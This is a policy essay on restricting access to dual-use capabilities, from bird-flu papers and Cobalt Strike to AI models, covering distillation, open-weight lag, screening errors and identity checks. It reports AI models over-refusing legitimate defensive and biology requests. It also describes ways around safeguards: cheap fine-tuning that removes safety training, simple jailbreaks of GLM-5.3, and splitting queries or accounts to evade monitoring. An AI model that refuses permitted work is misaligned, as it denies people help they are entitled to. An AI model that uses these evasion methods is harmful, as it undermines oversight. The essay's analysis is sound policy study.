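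The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions of the papers. It was unanimous about Kawaoka's but split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's, which also needed a Dutch export licence. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

The dispute delayed publication by about six months. In that time, researchers paused similar experiments and the US government adopted a policy for reviewing dual-use research. Anyone who wanted to misuse the papers would still need a suitable laboratory and training in virology. That rules out most people, but not a skilled insider of the kind the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

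### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a finished tool, so using it takes less skill than applying a scientific paper. Security testers use it to imitate an intruder who has already broken into a network. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), its owner, Fortra, vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls. Criminals avoided the vetting by stealing older versions and removing the licence protection. Microsoft links ransomware that used these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks delayed chemotherapy and other treatment.

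Nobody could retrieve the copied files. But attackers using Cobalt Strike need a server to send instructions to infected computers, and investigators can find it. On March 31, 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt the infrastructure behind the attacks, partly by asking internet providers to take servers offline.

Police in several countries joined in, and in an operation that culminated in July 2024 they reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, which took down 593 of them. Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 domains. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80 per cent in two years.

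The 80 per cent figure is Fortra's own and covers only copies seen in use, so it doesn't include unused copies that criminals still have. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the seized domains were generally under US jurisdiction. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*, Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of all detections of offensive security tools in 2025, although its share was declining. Some of those detections may have been of licensed testers, whose use is hard to distinguish from that of criminals. Recorded Future also found that rival tools such as RedGuard and Supershell had expanded notably, so some attackers may have switched.

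Even so, this is the best result of the five cases. The companies achieved it by targeting the servers, which they could locate and take away from the people using them.

### Why partial disclosure has no sweet spot

Shevlane explains why selective disclosure works for facts but rarely for designs. A government can announce how many warheads it has without revealing anything else about them. But a blueprint or a piece of code is "how to" information, which has many applications, and he sees no "sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the beneficial ones but too little for the harmful ones.

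His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. Users got no text unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they got everything, including the offensive replies. OpenAI took a similarly blunt measure in 2019 when it at first released only smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model, which were worse at harmless tasks too.

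The 40-bit browser key was meant to make encryption strong enough for online shopping but weak enough for intelligence agencies to break, and it was soon too weak for shopping as well. The bird flu board had the same difficulty, because the details it wanted to withhold were the ones that people monitoring the virus needed.

Shevlane's argument is weaker for information that becomes outdated. A researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the software's maker at once and publish all the details three months later. If the maker has issued a patch by then, publication does much less harm.

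For software, Shevlane proposes a different solution, which relies on a program being both information that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does something useful when it runs on a computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

### Weights, hosted use and outputs

A model's weights are information in Shevlane's sense and are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which someone could copy in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download.

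Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which retraining a model on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. The method also worked on a hosted model that customers were allowed to retrain, but the provider could withdraw that option.

A lack of tacit skill is less of a barrier to misusing a copied model than a copied article, because the model supplies some of the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu, completed roughly a third of the attack's 32 steps on its own before stalling. The network had no active defenders, so the test was easier than a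 real attack.

The equipment isn't much of an obstacle either, since people can rent it. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at this kind of attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attempt with the closed models used for comparison cost about $85.

When a provider hosts a tool as a service, customers can use it but the provider keeps the information. Lawyers still disagree about whether such use counts as an export.

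But a model's outputs are also information. If an approved tester gets Claude to write a working exploit, the tester can email it to anyone, and Anthropic can't get it back. Many outputs matter only to the person who asked for them, but a large number of them can help someone build a rival model.

### How distillation copies a model through its answers

To distil a model, a laboratory sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large set of prompts and saves the replies. It then trains its own model (the student) on each reply, one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token the teacher chose. In the simplest version, it minimises:

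loss = −Σ log P(teacher's next token | prompt and reply so far)

P is the probability the student gives that token. If P is 10 per cent, the token adds 2.3 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If P is 90 per cent, it adds only 0.1.

The student model is an incomplete copy because it is trained on the teacher model's replies, without access to its weights, and mostly learns the skills that the prompts call for. A provider can make the replies less informative by hiding the teacher's full reasoning and the probabilities it gave to other tokens. The provider can't hide the replies themselves, because customers are paying for them.

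### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs in training. This is good evidence that the practice, known as distillation, is common, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

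People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memo of April 23, 2026, said that such models don't match the original's full performance, although they may appear to on some tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example.

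Zhipu's next models support Lebovic's view. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, though safeguards may have lowered Fable's score. Still, practice can give a model skills that the model it imitates lacks, because each exploit is judged by whether it works. Anthropic has also accused Zhipu of distilling Claude, and a model that begins as a good imitation may learn more from practice, so it is hard to tell how much each method contributed.

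*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the most important question for policy is what would happen without American help. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If American companies slowed down, the homegrown part would keep growing, while distillers would have to wait for better American models to copy. The paper focuses on distillation because it may matter a great deal and looks comparatively easy to fix. Nobody has yet published a reliable estimate of either part.

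### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models is easier to estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

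Estimates of the lag tend to be longer for cybersecurity alone. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did the same for GLM-5.3 in October, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

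| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Several | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
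| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For judging an access restriction, the lag should be measured from when vetted users first get the capability to when an open-weight model offers something close enough to it.

### How long a restriction can matter

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to chosen defenders. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August and ran a brief controlled-access scheme of its own, giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks. By late September, Anthropic's researchers considered the head start to be over. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got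 past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

The restriction on that level of ability had therefore lasted about five months. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and may be inclined to stress the danger. Barry's estimate of six or seven months leaves it unclear whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Counting back from when the weights were due gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared, but counting back from Barry's analysis gives about the time it appeared.

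AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If the lag is five months, a testing firm that waits three weeks for approval loses about a seventh of it before starting. Any flaw it finds that isn't patched in the remaining time will still be there when attackers have a similar model.

A restriction could stop being useful even sooner if people switch to substitutes. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move use to places where nobody is watching. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That shows people disregard workplace rules, but it is weak evidence for whether a criminal refused by Anthropic would download an open-weight model.

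When the release of GLM-5.3 ended one head start for defenders, Anthropic already had newer Mythos models, which vetted defenders could use against attackers with an older level of ability. A continuing lead like this is useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can keep finding and fixing flaws. It would be much less useful against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because that help would stay dangerous after better models appeared. Once an open-weight model could provide such help, protection would depend more on controlling physical steps, for example by screening DNA orders.

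## Screening errors and the burden on legitimate users

A restriction on an AI model may help defenders for only a few months, but it burdens legitimate users from the first day. Any check on applicants can admit someone who means to misuse the capability or refuse someone with a good reason to want it. A gatekeeper can trade one error for the other by being stricter or more lenient, but needs better information to reduce both.

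When abusers are rare, screening usually wrongly refuses far more people than it wrongly admits. Most of the pain patients whom clinics turned away, and most of the money-transfer firms that lost their bank accounts, had probably done nothing wrong. Screening can also burden people who pass, as it did pathogen researchers, who had to spend time and money on it.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

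Suppose a million people apply for access to a model, and 100 of them plan to misuse it. A check catches 95 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

abusers flagged = 100 × 95% = 95

legitimate users flagged = 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

share of flagged users who are abusers = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99 per cent of flagged users are legitimate, and the screening misses five of the 100 abusers. Catching all 100 would raise the share of flagged users who are abusers to only 0.99 per cent. Halving the rate of false alarms would roughly double the current share, to 1.9 per cent.

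The table shows what happens if the gatekeeper refuses only people who fail both the first check and a second, equally accurate one, or if fewer people apply. In the smaller pool, only 20,000 people need the restricted capability, and 90 of them are abusers.

| Arrangement | Abusers refused | Legitimate users refused | Abusers as a share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, a million applicants | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
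| Second check, independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second check, half the false alarms repeated | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| One check, 20,000 applicants | 86 | 199 | 30% |
| Narrower pool and independent second check | 81 | 2 | 98% |

The second check spares nearly all the legitimate users but lets in about five more abusers. This works only if the errors are independent, so that a legitimate user who fails the first check is no more likely than other legitimate users to fail the second. If both checks rely on the same business register, the owner of a new firm may fail both.

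Two checks can also miss the same abuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 AI models on 542 biology prompts. Most of the models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which the researchers did not name for safety reasons. Using one of these models to check another's answers would probably do little to prevent this.

These calculations show that a flag is weak evidence against a person, but the check can still be worthwhile. The first check refuses about 105 legitimate users for each abuser it stops. If a wrongful refusal costs the user $500 on average, the check is worthwhile only if stopping an abuser prevents more than about $53,000 of damage. A pathogen attack would cause far more damage than that, but a spam campaign might not. The benefit is also smaller if the abuser can switch to an open-weight model.

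### Identity and purpose

Proof of identity shows who an applicant is, while evidence of purpose helps a gatekeeper judge what the applicant will do with access. Keeping a user's passport on file gives them reason to fear that the police could find them, gives investigators somewhere to start if something goes wrong, and makes it harder for the user to return after a ban. But a valid passport doesn't reveal intent. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company uses verification data only "to confirm who you are".

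A gatekeeper has to look at the applicant's work for evidence of purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. This should lower the proportion of abusers among the remaining applicants, though a malicious insider can still pass.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests to AI models from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused, deflected or gave a weakened answer in 12.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 43.8 per cent for requests about making systems more secure and zero for requests about analysing logs.

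The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of other requests. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation, the rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, although some of the refused requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

The models in the study are from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The problem remains, because an attacker can make the same claim as a defender. It is reasonable for a model to give unverified claims little weight, but in the study these claims made refusal more likely, and honest users had no way to prove them.

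### Wybitul's proposal

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed giving those users a way to prove such claims. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

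When a filter detects restricted material in a model's answer, the system looks up whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system withholds the answer and explains which check would unlock it. If the filter's result is uncertain, the system could give the answer but keep a more detailed log.

The proposal is most persuasive for requests that the provider would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can accept the refusal, as before, or complete the check and get an answer. Nobody is worse off, provided the check deters nearly all abusers and the provider doesn't start blocking more requests. The second condition is doubtful, because a provider that can send blocked customers to an application form has less reason to keep its filter narrow.

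Anthropic and OpenAI now do something similar. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* directs blocked security professionals to the Cyber Verification Program and life science organisations to a newer Life Sciences Verification Program. However, users apply to a programme in advance rather than unlocking one category of answer at a time.

Wybitul would also restrict some requests that models currently answer. An attacker can split a forbidden question into several that look harmless and combine the answers. Requiring credentials for the smaller questions would make this harder, but it would also burden people who now get answers without them.

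To estimate that burden, Wybitul considered a crude system that would require verification for every query about pathogens, and calculated that it would affect 0.85 per cent of use. The figure comes from a dataset of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose descriptions contained word fragments such as "virus", "microb" and "infect", after excluding some likely false matches.

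The word list is a rough measure of pathogen biology. It includes "neuro" and "genet", so it probably counts many conversations about brains and inherited traits. It could also miss a question about anthrax if the topic is described as homework help, and it excludes topics about agriculture, some of which may concern animal diseases. The dataset leaves out business customers, including many of the laboratories that would encounter such a system most often.

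A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of users. If someone has 50 conversations a year and each has an independent 0.85 per cent chance of being about pathogens, the chance of meeting the check at least once is:

1 − 0.9915<sup>50</sup> ≈ 35%

The real share would be lower, because biologists ask many of these questions and most people ask few. But the check could apply to nearly every conversation a virologist has for work.

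The estimate also assumes that the filter never wrongly flags conversations about other subjects. If it flagged 1 per cent of them, the share of all conversations affected would rise from 0.85 to 1.84 per cent, and most of those affected would have nothing to do with pathogens. Affecting about 2 per cent of conversations might still be acceptable to make a biological attack harder. But the figure is weak because it averages the burden over people who would barely notice the check and people who couldn't work without passing it.

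### How often AI safeguards refuse harmless requests

Wybitul compared the 0.85 per cent with an earlier estimate that one of Anthropic's filters wrongly refused about 0.5 per cent of queries. Newer figures vary much more by model and subject.

Marshall and colleagues' test included 144 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 398 risky ones that it should refuse for ordinary users. Most models wrongly refused less than 2 per cent of the harmless prompts, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7 per cent. Sonnet also refused the largest share of risky prompts, 96.4 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent.

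The researchers deliberately included harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, and Claude's wrongful refusals were concentrated among them. An ordinary biology student would therefore see fewer refusals than these figures suggest. The trade-off between the two errors can also change. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5 per cent of risky prompts, up from 45.5 per cent, while its refusals of harmless ones barely changed.

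Anthropic chose a much stricter setting for Claude Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8 per cent of its broader set of tasks went to a weaker Claude model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a new filter, introduced on August 7, that cut these biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, because Anthropic considers them dual-use. The 85 per cent figure covers all switches, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

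Later models vary in how often they refuse harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused harmless ones more often. In Anthropic's July tests, Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of wrongly refusing ordinary requests among recent models. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity that blocks some harmless work.

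Switching a request to a weaker model burdens the user less than refusing it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the two models, argues that without occasional switches, users would realistically have only the weaker model. This is a fair argument for a programmer who loses Fable on one request in 20, but it offers little to a biologist whose requests are nearly all switched.

Some legitimate users also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. To make organised attacks on its safeguards more expensive, Anthropic charges for biology requests to Claude Opus 5.5 that it blocks before the model produces any output. It says this category is among those with the fewest false alarms. The filters also scan files and search results, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a block.

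OpenAI sometimes applies extra checks to whole accounts as well as individual requests. It says that a high volume of potentially risky cyber or biology requests can lead to temporary checks on everything a user asks certain GPT-5.6 models, including unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that software developers may temporarily lose some access while the company reviews suspicious activity. Security professionals are especially likely to send many potentially risky cyber requests, so volume alone is a poor way to tell them from attackers.

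### Who can't pass the check

Anthropic requires a physical government photo ID and doesn't accept photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. A refugee with only temporary papers or someone whose passport has just expired could fail the check. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form afterwards, but retaking the photograph won't help an applicant who has no acceptable document.

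Independent researchers may have the right documents but lack an institution. They can apply for Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier, but Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and OpenAI's biology research programmes are for organisations. A biologist between jobs may therefore no longer qualify, even though their skills and intentions haven't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

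People in excluded countries can't improve their chances of getting access by providing better evidence. Suppose 10,000 people in one country want access and ten of them are abusers. A ban on the whole country refuses 9,990 legitimate users, whereas the check in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 100 and still catch nine or ten abusers. The ban is therefore hard to justify by the number of abusers alone, though a provider might reasonably expect the check to work less well where it can't verify documents or where the state could force a company to share its access.

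Even successful applicants take on the risk that their identity documents or facial data will be stolen, and they cannot change their faces as they would a password. Techzine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's revised privacy policy for consumer plans allowed it to collect identity documents, photographs or videos, and measurements of facial geometry. Anthropic says its contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal.

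A breach at IDScan, which checks identity documents for banks, gun shops and other businesses, shows how large such a leak can be. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that a criminal marketplace was selling access to the scans and millions of other identity documents. IDScan confirmed a breach on September 4 but told search engines not to list the notice.

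A later filing put the number of people affected at 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). The marketplace counted scans, so a person whose licence several shops had checked could appear more than once, which may explain part of the difference. Criminals can also use stolen documents to impersonate people in other identity checks. Anthropic refuses scans and uses live selfies, which should make this harder.

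A provider can limit the damage from leaks by collecting documents from fewer users. If it stores the documents of a million users and the whole collection has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, an average of 10,000 people a year will have their documents exposed. If it checks only the 20,000 who need the restricted capability, the average falls to 200.

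## How hosted AI access differs from the precedents

AI companies' identity checks resemble those at a bank, and Anthropic's access tiers resemble the extra rules for laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. These precedents suggest that the AI controls will work as well only if the mechanism that makes the original controls work also operates in hosted AI, despite the differences between the settings.

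Closing large precursor wholesalers in 1995 tripled the price of methamphetamine because producers had few other suppliers. Few companies make the most capable AI models, so restricting those models could have a similar effect. Open-weight models might undo that effect, since they catch up within months. Methamphetamine prices also fell back to their earlier level within four months, so even this successful precedent is evidence of only a temporary benefit.

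### What a failed analogy can teach

Proposals for governing AI often borrow from nuclear controls, and critics reply that the technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and needs no ingredient like plutonium that a few suppliers can withhold. A country also either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas a slightly better model is only slightly more useful.

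Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that differences between the two technologies can be informative. Because inspectors can account for uranium but cannot count the copies of a file, several researchers concluded that governments should concentrate on the chips that run AI, which are physical objects.

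In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One work in the review concludes that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so the review probably leaves out many people who found the comparison useless. Some of the researchers warn that nuclear history happened only once, which makes it hard to tell a general lesson from an accident of the Cold War.

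### Hosted AI beside the six precedents

| Regime | Object of control | What the gatekeeper sees | How fast access can end | Who decides | Appeal | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI | Accounts, kinds of request | Requests and replies | Seconds, but users keep outputs | Provider | Usually only to the provider | Rival and open-weight models |
| Chemicals | Listed substances | Declared sites, not homes | Future sales only | Governments and sellers | Little against a shop's refusal | Unlisted chemicals, imports |
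| Pathogens | Listed agents, people, buildings | Inventories, inspections | Quick suspension, slower removal of material | Government | To the agency | Natural sources, synthetic DNA |
| Prescription drugs | Scheduled drugs | Nothing after dispensing | At once for a pharmacy's future sales | Doctor and pharmacist | Hearing and court for a pharmacy, little for a patient | Other opioids, street drugs |
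| Bank accounts | Accounts, transfers | Transactions | Quickly, but not for money already sent | Bank, under detailed law | Limited against closure, none against a report | Cash, other banks |
| Exports | Listed items, destinations, end uses | Occasional site checks | Future shipments only | Government | To the agency, little court review | Foreign suppliers |
| Online software | Accounts | Activity on the provider's servers | Seconds | Provider | Usually to the provider | Rival services, pirated programs |

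### Visible requests and hidden purposes

An AI provider normally sees every request and reply, whereas a pharmacist does not see how a drug is used after the sale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists other information that could help a provider recognise misuse, such as the user's earlier conversations and those of other users.

When a second company hosts a model, it may also keep records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Google's cloud service logs prompts and replies for 60 days when customers use certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable. Google keeps these logs regardless of how the model's developer handles its own data.

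A request with a harmful purpose can look ordinary, and a careful attacker can split a project among several accounts or companies so that no provider sees enough to become suspicious. Keeping more logs won't solve this unless providers compare them.

An AI provider can sometimes learn more about a user's purpose over time by looking at their requests. If an approved vaccine laboratory starts asking how to break into a bank's network, the provider can notice that this doesn't match the laboratory's stated work and investigate. This wouldn't catch a dishonest vaccine researcher whose requests all concern vaccines. Seeing requests gives the provider an advantage over a pharmacy, but mainly against users who are careless or whose plans require them to make requests outside their stated work.

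### What a user keeps after losing access

An AI provider can cut off a user in seconds, whereas an official who closes a pathogen laboratory still has to deal with the pathogens stored there. But the user keeps whatever the model has already produced, which matters more if one answer is enough to cause harm than if the user needs continued help.

Suppose a provider has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing misuse at each step, and closes the account before the user gets that step's answer. The chance that the user finishes is:

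one step: 0.9 = 90%

32 steps: 0.9<sup>32</sup> ≈ 3%

Revocation could be a strong defence against a long attack but a weak one against somebody who needs only a single dangerous protocol. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. If the provider had an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting the attacker and revoking access at each step, the attacker would have about a 3 per cent chance of finishing. Real attackers would do better than that, because they can open another account or finish with an open-weight model. The detection chances may also not be independent, since a provider that misses one step may miss the next for the same reason.

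Export law offers little help in controlling what a user takes away from a hosted model. To defend its June order, the Commerce Department could argue that giving a foreigner access to a model amounts to releasing the model's technology, because the foreigner might distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make model access one.

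Fast revocation also makes mistakes more harmful. If the DEA wrongly suspends a pharmacy, its customers can try another one nearby. The June order led Anthropic to cut off everyone using the model at issue, which the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### One model with countless uses

A listed chemical is the same substance whoever buys it, but a general AI model can both draft a will and write an exploit, so listing the whole model restricts both uses. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about education: more physics PhDs could help a country build weapons, but nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

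A developer can restrict access to individual capabilities instead of whole models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two ways to do this. The developer could make one version of a model with a dual-use capability and another without it, and give vetted users a separate, secure connection to the version with the capability. Or, as in Wybitul's proposal, it could check for permission only when a request involves the restricted capability.

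This is a good answer to the problem of generality, but the developer still has to decide what counts as having the capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that much of the capability comes from the software and expertise around a model. In the paper's tests, an assisted system scored nine out of nine and an autonomous one scored zero. By the paper's own account, however, the assisted system took months of design and uncommon skills. Restricting the best models may therefore still stop a typical attacker, even if not an expert.

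Which models count as equally dangerous can also depend on the test. About three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported that another developer's model had scored 71.4 per cent on expert cyber tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. However, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a CAISI test of building working exploits on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. A regulator who relied on the exploit test might restrict only Mythos Preview, while one who relied on AISI's tasks would have to restrict its rival as well.

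### Sellers who write their own rules

Like AI developers, banks earn money from the customers they vet, but the law specifies whom banks must identify, and regulators can fine them for failing to do so. AI developers mostly write their own rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that restricting a model to a small group can make its defensive benefits depend on the vendor's private decisions.

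Legislators have focused more on how developers manage risk than on which customers get access. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Office's powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them are set out in published law. By contrast, a US executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give the government previews of certain models, but the threshold for choosing them is classified.

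A draft bill under negotiation in the US Senate would go further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026).

The best argument for leaving access decisions to sellers is that they understand their models and can correct a bad rule quickly. Anthropic also publishes its criteria for cyber access, whereas the government sent its June order in a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have to send such letters to one company at a time.

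That argument supports a clear law more than it supports private control. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could leave individual access decisions to developers but require them to give reasons and allow outside appeals. Britain's fraud database already combines private decisions with review by an independent ombudsman.

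### Google DeepMind's case for vetting

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents vetting as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring, securing the weights and training models to refuse harmful requests. A developer would decide which uses justify access, then ask applicants what they intend to do, much as universities review dual-use experiments. The developer could also verify applicants' identities, check their names against lists of known terrorists and review their past requests.

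After approval, the developer would watch for the warning signs that banks use, such as unexpectedly heavy use, a change in who owns the account, or a connection from a sanctioned country. It would penalise attempts to evade monitoring, as American law penalises splitting up cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues for giving verified virologists access to dual-use capabilities and removing it if they try to bypass safeguards.

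These procedures are sensible, but the argument for them is that banks and DNA companies use them, and there is little evidence of how much harm they prevent. Some would also be easier for established users to pass. A researcher with a new account has no past requests to show, while a patient attacker can build up a harmless record. According to Google DeepMind's paper, a provider might have to ban VPNs, which hide a user's location, before it could trust location as a warning sign. A ban would burden people who use VPNs for privacy.

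### Anti-money-laundering rules as a model

Ansari compares model use with three activities that governments already monitor: financial transactions, the side effects of drugs on sale, and aviation safety. Ansari considers anti-money-laundering monitoring the closest of the three, because banks and AI providers both handle huge numbers of small transactions. Arms control treaties fit model training better, since training happens in a few large facilities.

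Ansari's first lesson is that checking customers on this scale is feasible if the law clearly defines which companies must do it. But the evidence that bank checks prevent crime is weak. AI use may also be harder to check, because many requests come from programs rather than directly from people.

Another lesson is that regulators should adjust reporting thresholds as they learn. Banking provides mixed evidence that they will. The general American threshold for cash reports has been $10,000 since the 1970s, despite inflation. However, FinCEN has set a much lower threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border.

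Criminals can move money between countries to evade controls, so governments set common standards through the Financial Action Task Force and exchange financial intelligence through the Egmont Group. AI providers have begun sharing signs of distillation but have no comparable system, so a customer can spread a suspicious project among providers in several countries to avoid detection.

The other two regimes suggest remedies for weaknesses in the banking model. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects themselves, so they depend less on the seller's account. Banks file needless reports because they fear liability, while aviation authorities separate safety reports from legal liability, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes.

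Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control model use, and found that companies already sell technology that could support 15 of them. But none was adequate against a powerful state running a model on its own computers. Ansari judged that only one would be a central tool under industry self-regulation, compared with seven under national law. These scores are one researcher's judgement, but they support the case for giving private rules some legal backing.

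### How restriction could backfire

Gomes's argument that restriction drives people to unmonitored services is mainly about limits on open-weight models, so it doesn't automatically apply to vetting the users of hosted models. Gomes also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities.

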